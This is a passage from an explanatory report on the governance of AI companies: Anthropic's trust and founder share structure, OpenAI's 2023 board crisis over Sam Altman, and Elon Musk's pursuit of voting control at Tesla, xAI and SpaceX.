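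The two sides may be describing the same discussions. Joint funding by many countries can look like cooperation to the company that proposes it and like extortion to a country that feels it has to pay. A country that refused to join a space station would lose its place in a shared project, but in Clark's version it would have to fear what the others were buying. OpenAI, which was founded to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, would then have been using that fear to raise money. Clark has an interest in making OpenAI look bad, and Brockman in making the idea sound harmless, but the threatened resignations suggest that at least some staff took it as a real plan.

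### What the trust holds

Anthropic's founders wanted a company that would keep its safety commitments under commercial pressure. They made it a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to choose most of the company's directors.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company intends to have five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor the public can vote them out.

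The trust owns a single share of a special class of stock, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered its shares for public sale, the Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no claim on profits and no vote on most questions put to shareholders. The directors they elect, rather than the trustees themselves, vote on the company's decisions.

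The anonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held the seven board seats on 7 October 2026, before the company went public. Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could fill the other four seats. It had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, who was chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and, as loops inferred by elimination, Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

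With one seat vacant, the trust's three directors could only tie with the other three, and the company's rules let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months, Amodei could have defeated the trust's directors on ordinary business even if they voted together. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat.

The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model, and its directors could then try to stop them. Nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But in early October the agreement that governs the trust was still private. It presumably let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, according to loops, who also noted that a second private agreement might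 limit the trust's choice of directors. For three years, then, outsiders could not verify how much protection the trust offered.

### One share for seven founders

The public offering gave the founders a new source of power. Anthropic filed its registration publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Just before the offering closed, Anthropic was to issue one share of Class F stock to Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own together.

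| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
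| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The number of votes carried by the Class F share rises in proportion to the Class A total. If all the Class A shares together have 1,000 votes, it has about 1,004, and if Anthropic sells enough new shares to double that total, it has about 2,008. A founder with ordinary ten-vote shares gradually loses voting power as a company sells stock, but Anthropic's founders will not. Each founder also holds between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares. In *Form 4* (2026), Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, reported selling shares on 27 November for about $90 to $92 each, a price that made each founder's holding worth roughly $22 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

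No founder controls the special share alone. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the share's votes, so the Amodei siblings need two of the other five founders. Libnanews explains that if the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the Class A shareholders' vote. The founders therefore have a strong reason to settle their differences in private, because otherwise public investors decide.

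The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasted this arrangement with the public offering of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk. The founders' arrangement does avoid what Sutskever and Brockman objected to in 2017, one man's path to absolute control. But Anthropic justifies it by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and every founder who wants control could say the same. These seven also left OpenAI as a group and have stayed together since. They can restrain one another if one of them goes wrong, but they are less likely to notice a mistake they all share.

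Large investors have little voting power at Anthropic. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%. Their influence comes from supplying and funding the company, much as Microsoft's did at OpenAI. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

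The founders' privilege is supposed to end eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The trust would keep its right to choose most directors. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms ending in different years, making it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. But some of the founders could easily stay for decades, and they say the important decisions about AI will come much sooner.

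### Could the trust dismiss Amodei?

The trustees cannot fire the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to act through the directors they elect. On a full board of seven, all four trust directors would have to vote for dismissal if the other three opposed it. The trustees could replace a director who refused, so on paper they can force a dismissal if they are determined and have filled every seat. While one seat was empty, the vote could have tied three to three, which would have left Amodei in his job even if his conflict of interest kept him from breaking the tie.

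He would not necessarily lose his influence if he lost his job. The founders' share lets them choose who fills the board seats that the trust does not fill, so they could keep him on the board.

The founders may also be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The blogger thezvi reached this conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* after reading the whole filing. The employees would vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This power protects the company against trustees who are foolish or captured by an outside interest. It also makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree, and a popular chief executive whom outsiders had just dismissed could probably count on the support of both.

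Requiring the employees' agreement does limit the founders, because some employees joined Anthropic for its safety mission and could refuse to help override trustees who were defending it. But the employees' jobs and usually much of their wealth depend on the company, and the founders hired many of them. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within a week.

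The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. It had an obvious occasion to do so in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that they were safe. The trustees may have agreed with the change or argued against it in private. The trust's power to appoint directors can also influence managers without a public fight, but outsiders cannot distinguish that influence from deference.

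thezvi calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its choices of directors largely support him. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan know how to run or oversee large organisations, which is valuable, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. Liddell and Narasimhan nevertheless make up the board's safety and risk committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee that handles board nominations. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

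The trust is therefore stronger than the safeguards DeepMind had against Google. It could restrain Amodei if his co-founders or staff also doubted him, but it probably could not restrain all of them together.

### Companies that might seize power

Amodei extends the fear that drove him out of OpenAI to his whole industry. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. This is unusual for the head of an AI company to write, but he is right to include them, because a laboratory has its newest models before anyone else, controls the computers that run them and employs the people who understand them best.

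Anthropic has also refused to help the powerful at least once at its own expense. Its policies forbid customers to use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that it drop those limits. Amodei declined, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation the government had historically reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei's refusal is good evidence that his concern about concentrated power is sincere. But he made the decision as chief executive, so it provides little evidence of what would restrain him if his views changed.

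Critics reply that Anthropic makes the same argument as the companies it warns about. It has long voiced concern that authoritarian or malicious actors could gain control of AI, and it builds the technology partly so that more careless developers will not be the only ones at the frontier. In 2015, Altman gave Musk much the same reason for starting a laboratory, with Google as the worse developer.

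The filing gives the critics some support. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. That position is reasonable, because a company that stopped alone might lose the lead to a less careful rival, but every leading company can say the same about the others. People who believe a decisive lead is possible also expect automated AI research to turn a small advantage into a permanent one, so Anthropic is pursuing the capability that would make its own controls matter most.

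The need for money has pushed the company in the same direction. Clark, one of its co-founders, has said, "The system of capital markets says, Go faster." In 2025 Amodei told employees in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators". Seven years earlier, he had objected to Altman's tokens because Putin might end up owning some. The tokens would have bought access to AGI itself, whereas a Gulf fund might get only profits and perhaps no votes. Still, he had come to accept an outcome he disliked because the race was so expensive.

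## OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, November 2023

Amodei left OpenAI because he distrusted Altman. Sutskever stayed, and three years later he helped dismiss Altman, using a power that the founders had written into OpenAI's structure.

### Four votes out of six

A charity, OpenAI, Inc., controlled OpenAI's business. OpenAI (2023) called it "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in 2026 that a nonprofit's directors ordinarily owe their loyalty to its mission and may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but nobody seriously disputed this part of his testimony.

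Altman had often cited the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #12*, Altman used to say, "The board can fire me. That's important."

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chair) and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. The outsiders made up only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's or Brockman's vote to remove Altman.

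Sutskever had doubted Altman's judgement since 2017. In October 2025 he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year beforehand, but had to wait until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The board reached that point after several directors left in quick succession. He would not call this planning, because for most of that time he did not think removal was feasible (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

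Altman was also thinking about the board's membership. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the board would have split three to three.

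### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever told the outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo, according to his deposition. The news site gentic.news reports that he compiled roughly 70 pages of material in total, which may include a separate memo about Brockman. He sent the memo to the three outside directors in a disappearing format because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

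Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. One example involved Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those conditions were unfair, but he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Sutskever was himself a party to some of the disputes he reported. In one, he wrote that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

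Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Altman had lost his previous job, at Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not ask that executive about it. He suggested several people for the directors to interview, but did not know of any discussion among the directors about interviewing them. He answered "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to these people himself.

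The weakness matters most for the complaint about safety. The memo described a dispute over whether the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release, had to review the new GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that it did not need one. But Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had thought he knew, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

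The directors also had evidence that did not come from Sutskever. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account, reports that Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to discover that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

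Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she had given the same account publicly two years earlier. A director can check such claims, at least in principle, by comparing what the chief executive told the board with the committee's records. These claims support the charge that Altman was not candid better than Sutskever's secondhand stories do.

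### Distrust and fear

Journalists have found evidence that the board dismissed Altman because it could no longer believe him, and also that it did so because it feared what he would do with AGI. The court testimony is mostly about trust.

The fear appears most clearly in Sutskever's remark to three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) repeats both quotations from an Atlantic article by Karen Hao. According to the New Yorker investigation that Semafor summarised, some directors read the memos as proof that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted".

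Under oath, the same people talked mainly about Altman's management. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026)). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

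Altman denied being dishonest. Musk's lawyer opened the cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg.

The outside review supports the view that the firing was about trust. After Altman returned, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board's decision followed a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. This contradicts a theory popular during the crisis, that the firing came from deep disagreements over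 commercial speed and safety. Willison (2023) read early reporting as strong support for that theory.

OpenAI published only a summary of the lawyers' report, and the directors who chose what to publish had taken their seats in the deal that brought Altman back. They had a reason to reassure customers that nobody had found a safety problem. The summary still supports the old board in part. It says the board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the board acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted, but the lawyers found only that the directors could choose whether to remove him.

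Zvi argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. A third possibility is that they sincerely believed a case that was partly hearsay, and could reasonably have investigated for another month before deciding.

The two motives, loss of trust and the prospect of AGI, are also connected. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built "to resist pressure from investors", but she said it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. Outside directors know little about a laboratory beyond what its managers tell them. If the chief executive might be wrong or evasive about three safety approvals, they cannot rely on him to tell them that a new system is close to AGI. McCauley worried about this partly because she thought the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". The directors probably voted to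 remove Altman because they had lost trust in him, and the prospect of AGI probably explains why some of them thought they could not wait.

Sutskever and Brockman's case against Musk in 2017 would have applied to anybody, but the 2023 complaint was about Altman's character, and a more honest chief executive would have resolved it. Sutskever has since moved back towards the general worry. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good with power, and that picking that person will be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. If he is right, replacing Altman would have helped less than limiting what any chief executive could do.

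### The five days

The directors voted one by one on Altman's removal during a secret 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November. When they told him the next day, he asked, "How can I help?" They urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he said he would. Within hours he changed his mind and "declared war on OpenAI's board", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

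In its public statement, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as OpenAI's president the same day. Three more people left by that evening, including Pachocki, the director of research (SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023)). McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words.

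OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She had a point, because a charity exists for its purpose and OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing in some circumstances, though the remark later made her sound reckless. Her answer was much less persuasive as a plan for that weekend. The researchers would still have had their skills and Microsoft its licence to the models, so closing OpenAI would mainly have moved its work into an ordinary company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

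Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, yet she spent her two days in charge working to bring him back. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

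Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and on Monday it confirmed it was ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The Pragmatic Engineer estimated that, for a few hours, OpenAI could plausibly have shrunk to about 30 people. On Tuesday night, 21 November, the board announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive.

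Sutskever had changed sides by then. He signed the staff letter, expressed regret for his "participation in the board's actions" and voted to reinstate Altman. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan. He said he was not worried about losing his equity. He most likely changed sides because he thought the firing was about to destroy OpenAI.

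At the trial in May 2026, when his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, Sutskever stood by the memo's main charges about Altman's conduct (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026)). He believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to go easy on Altman, so his criticism deserves more weight than a rival's would.

### The call to Anthropic

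Over the same weekend, the remaining directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei on which Anthropic was excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify. The talks ended almost at once. Microsoft's right to block a merger, which Dario Amodei had discovered in 2019, would have been an obvious obstacle if it was still in force.

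Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Questioning Sutskever, OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Toner had a conflict of interest. Toner had once had links to Open Philanthropy, which had links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but knew only vaguely about the rest. Such connections are common in the small field of AI safety. They would have been a good reason for Toner to leave the decision to others, but they don't show that anyone planned the firing to benefit Anthropic.

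One argument for the merger was that it would have ended a race between two leading laboratories, much as OpenAI's charter envisaged. But it would also have put both laboratories under Amodei, with fewer competitors to restrain him. The directors had just learned how hard it was to dismiss a popular chief executive, and they would have been putting another in charge of a larger company. A board that feared one person's power over AGI probably could not have decided on the merger properly in a weekend.

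### Why the vote did not hold

Although no court or shareholder overruled the directors, they gave way because they could not stop the people and resources that made OpenAI valuable from leaving.

The employees were the hardest to replace. Many were probably loyal to Altman, but they also had equity that would be worth little if the company collapsed. Microsoft offered to hire them together, so nobody had to risk leaving alone, and it had the computers they would need. Microsoft, an investor with no seat on the board, could therefore offer them nearly everything OpenAI did except the nonprofit's supervision.

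Sutskever and Brockman had expected the threat of staff resignations to weaken as AGI approached, but it was still strong in 2023. Staff used it to get a chief executive reinstated rather than to restrain one. If the threat does weaken, a board that still controls the company's computers might find it easier to dismiss someone over staff objections.

The directors made their position worse. The review found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They didn't expect the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the rush on their inexperience "in board matters". They were also reluctant to explain themselves afterwards, so employees heard Altman's side and very little of theirs.

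The directors had some reason for secrecy. Sutskever believed that Altman would end the discussions if he heard about them, and Altman had already been discussing Toner's removal. But the directors could have kept the secret until the vote and then published their strongest examples, such as the GPT-4 approvals. They could also have secured Murati's support, or at least found out that they did not have it. A better-prepared board might have won, but it would still have needed Microsoft to stand aside. Microsoft had good reason to prefer Altman, with whom it had built its AI business.

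Toner, one of the directors, said that an OpenAI lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### The board before and after

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley |
| After the agreement of 21 November | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
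| From March 2024 | The same three, with Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo |

D'Angelo was the only director who voted for the firing and kept his seat. The old board won a concession in the settlement, since Altman returned without a board seat and regained it only after the outside review. Brockman did not get his seat back in March. On paper the new board was also more independent, because only one of its seven members worked at OpenAI, compared with three of six before.

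The new board members had different experience from their predecessors. Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and Simo was chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Directors with this kind of experience are less likely to mishandle a dismissal. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Her team studied the danger of a few companies holding disproportionate AI capability, and OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team.

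The board also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which would help future directors hear complaints without relying on one executive's screenshots. None of these changes affected what employees or Microsoft could do if the board fired Altman again. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, published in April 2026, the columnist Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination".

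### Coup or safeguard

Within a day, people were calling the firing a "Board coup" (Fortune, 2023). There is a serious case for the label. Sutskever waited for a friendly majority, helped assemble evidence in secret and voted out two fellow directors without giving Altman a hearing. He also had his own disputes with Altman over how to run research. The four remaining directors would have chosen the next chief executive and any new directors, and nobody outside the board could have voted them out. For a few days they had legal control of a leading AI laboratory, and they considered handing it to a rival whose leaders had fallen out with Altman.

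But the directors acted oddly for people who wanted power. None of them became chief executive. They gave the job to Murati, who had Altman's trust, and then to Shear, who soon demanded that they justify themselves. The proposed merger with Anthropic would have put its leaders in charge instead of them. Three of the four directors gave up their seats within a week, although they could legally have stayed and let the employees leave. Taylor, who had no obvious reason to flatter his predecessors, said the review concluded that they had acted in good faith (OODAloop (2024)).

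The evidence suggests that the directors were using the check the founders had designed, but used it badly. Sutskever, who had the decisive vote, had more mixed motives than the outside directors. The board could still have been right that it could not trust Altman.

The board's power is harder for defenders of the firing to justify. Four people, relying partly on hearsay, could decide who would lead a company that hoped to build AGI, and no one had a quick legal way to correct them if they were wrong. The staff's revolt overruled them, whether or not they were wrong, but employees owe no duty to humanity and had money at stake. Musk told the jury in 2026 that having someone untrustworthy in charge of AI is "a very big danger for the whole world" (RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026)). The directors had reached much the same conclusion about Altman, but found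 that they could not act on it without the staff's consent.

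## Elon Musk's demand for voting control at Tesla and his later AI companies

On 15 January 2024, eight weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Musk wrote on X that he was "uncomfortable growing Tesla to be a leader in AI & robotics" without about 25% voting control, a much larger share than he had. He wanted "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. In 2017, he had also called a quarter the minimum share of influence he wanted on OpenAI's planned board.

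### A threat to build elsewhere

Musk could already build AI at xAI, which he had founded in 2023 as an alternative to Google and OpenAI. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that his threat could infringe his duties as Tesla's chief executive. A chief executive has to act in the company's interests, and Musk was telling Tesla's shareholders that he might take what he saw as its future elsewhere unless they nearly doubled his share of the votes. In his favour, he made the demand openly, and the shareholders could refuse.

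The demand was also connected to his pay. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla's directors were waiting for a Delaware court to rule on his 2018 award, worth $55 billion, before they prepared another. Musk wrote that the new plan was "primarily about ensuring the right amount of voting influence". But Tesla has only one class of shares, with one vote each, so any award that gave him more votes would also make him richer. His request therefore doesn't show whether he mainly wanted influence over AI or much more stock.

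### The robot army and the pay vote

Musk gave a fuller explanation on an earnings call in October 2025, asking whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", he could "just be ousted at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Musk's pay under a SpaceX-Tesla merger*. He was referring to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and by "army" he probably meant a workforce, since he estimated on the same call that one robot could do five times as much work in a year as a person. Still, people who worry about lock-in would want whoever commands a million obedient robots to be easy to remove, and Musk was asking to be hard to remove.

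Musk did accept a limit on his control. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he said it should still be possible to fire him "if I go insane".

Tesla's board had approved a new award on 3 September, subject to a shareholder vote. According to a summary by the pay consultants Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), Musk could earn 423,743,904 restricted shares, about 12% of the shares outstanding, in 12 equal parts. For each part, Tesla has to reach a market value target, from $2 trillion up to $8.5 trillion, and Musk has to meet an operating goal. According to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*, the goals include delivering one million robots and putting one million robotaxis into commercial service. If he met every goal, he would have about 29% of the votes, but by November 2026 he had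 met none.

This design partly addresses his worry, since he would gain votes as he built the robots. It also gives the other shareholders something in return for their lost influence, because he would get no new votes unless Tesla grew enormously.

The two main firms that advise investors on how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, both recommended rejecting the award. Glass Lewis (2025) called it "excessively dilutive", meaning the new shares would shrink everybody else's stake too much. Tesla (2025) responded by accusing the advisers of "one-size-fits-all thinking" and pointed out that its market value had grown twentyfold between March 2018 and August 2025. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, argued in another filing that the award was "about voting influence" rather than Musk's economic interest. In her letter to shareholders on 27 October, she said the fundamental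 question was whether they wanted to keep Musk as chief executive.

The growth in Tesla's value is a good answer to the complaint about cost, but it does not settle Musk's own question of how hard it should be to remove the person in charge of the robots. If anything, a board that tells shareholders they must pay to keep a chief executive has shown it would be reluctant to dismiss him.

On 6 November 2025 shareholders approved the award with more than 75% of the votes cast. They had reason to fear that Musk would leave or take his best ideas elsewhere if they refused, and many may therefore have voted yes without accepting his argument about robots.

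### What a quarter of the votes can do

A large shareholder has more power than the size of the stake suggests, because many other shareholders do not vote. If holders of 70% of Tesla's shares vote, and Musk votes his full 25% stake, he casts 25/70, or about 36%, of the votes. Winning an ordinary vote then takes just over 35% of the company's shares, so Musk needs only about another 10%, while his opponents need nearly four-fifths of the 45% held by the other voters.

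| Musk's stake | His share of votes cast at 70% turnout | Share of other voters needed to defeat him |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (July 2025) | 19% | More than 61% |
| 20% (roughly his stake in late 2026) | 29% | More than 70% |
| 25% (his request) | 36% | More than 78% |
| 29% (if he meets every goal) | 41% | More than 85% |

Assuming 70% turnout is realistic. At the November 2025 meeting, shareholders cast about 2.45 billion votes for or against a proposal to elect every director annually, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on Denholm's re-election*. If 423.7 million shares were about 12% of the total, Tesla had roughly 3.5 billion shares, and about 70% of them were voted. A fight over dismissing Musk would probably raise turnout. At 90% turnout, his opponents would need about 69% of the other votes to outvote a 25% stake.

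Tesla's rules make removal harder still. Shareholders elect only three of the nine directors each year, for three-year terms, so opponents who won all three seats in one year would still be a minority on the board and would have to win again the next year. The proposal to elect every director annually received 54% of the votes cast. But Tesla replied that changing its governing documents requires two-thirds of all outstanding shares, and less than 40% had supported the proposal. At 70% turnout, a change would need about 95% of the votes cast, so Musk could have blocked one with just his 13% stake.

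Shareholders at the 2025 meeting also considered a proposal to abolish such supermajority rules. Tesla was still citing the two-thirds requirement a year later, so it evidently did not take effect. ISS thought the board should at least have asked shareholders in 2026 to vote on a binding proposal for annual elections.

Musk's formula is therefore only half right. A quarter of the votes would certainly make him influential. Shareholders could overturn him if he had plainly gone mad and almost everyone agreed, but replacing most of the board would take them more than a year. If reasonable people disagreed about his judgement, he would very likely win. The nine-member board, which includes him, could dismiss him much faster, and no number of shareholder votes directly removes that power. His promise that he could be fired depends mainly on whether directors he has helped to keep in office would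 be willing to do it.

### Activists instead of rivals

On a call in July 2025, Musk said he did not want so little control that he could be "easily ousted by activist shareholders", but he conceded that the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy" (Fortune, 2025). Activist shareholders buy a stake in a company and campaign to change its strategy or management, usually to raise its share price.

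This fear differs from the one Musk had about Larry Page or Demis Hassabis. He again demanded influence because the technology would be powerful, but this time he wanted to keep out investors who had no AI laboratory. INET, an economics research institute, interprets his demand as a defence against hedge funds that extract profits from successful companies. On that reading, he would have had much the same reason to want 25% if Tesla had only ever made cars.

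A better argument for Musk is that Tesla's ownership is scattered, so someone with enough money could buy a large stake to gain command of its robots. A founder with a quarter of the votes would make that much harder. In this version of the argument, the buyer is the feared rival. But Musk's quoted remarks are about keeping his own position, and he did not explain why a chief executive chosen by an activist would use the robots worse than he would. His position was also not obviously in danger, since shareholders approved his award by three to one against the advice of both proxy firms.

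Musk was also trying to build AGI at xAI, not Tesla. On the October call, he described xAI's model, Grok, as the attempt at AGI and thought Tesla's models were perhaps 5 to 10% of its size. So if the danger of AGI was the reason for limiting his control, the limit mattered most at xAI.

### xAI moves into SpaceX

xAI began as a public benefit corporation and has reportedly given up that status. That is awkward for a man who was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose, but it did not affect how many votes he had.

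In March 2025 xAI acquired X, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as mergers between companies "under common control". Musk already controlled all three companies. SpaceX's public offering that summer let outsiders buy part of an AGI developer but gave them very little say in it.

SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public. Each carries one vote, while each Class B share carries ten. Before the offering, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's (2026) report on the first version of the filing. Fortune (2026), using an amended version, reported a figure of about 82.4% after the offering, while Reuters was still using 85% in November. Both figures are far above the 25% he had asked for at Tesla.

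A second rule lets Musk keep control of the board even if SpaceX issues so many new shares that he loses his overall majority. Class B shareholders elect most of the directors, so he can choose them for as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes. In the first filing, Class B made up about 46% of all shares. Just over half of the Class B shares, or about 23% of the company, would therefore have been enough to control the board. At Tesla, a slightly larger stake of 25% would give him influence, but the other shareholders could still in principle outvote him.

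SpaceX's board also let Musk vote all the shares in his award before he had earned them. This brought him to 85% of the votes before he had met any of the award's goals, according to a Reuters investigation published by CNA. He earns one part of the award only if he raises SpaceX's market value and settles a million people on Mars. He earns the other part only if he reaches further value targets and builds space data centres that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

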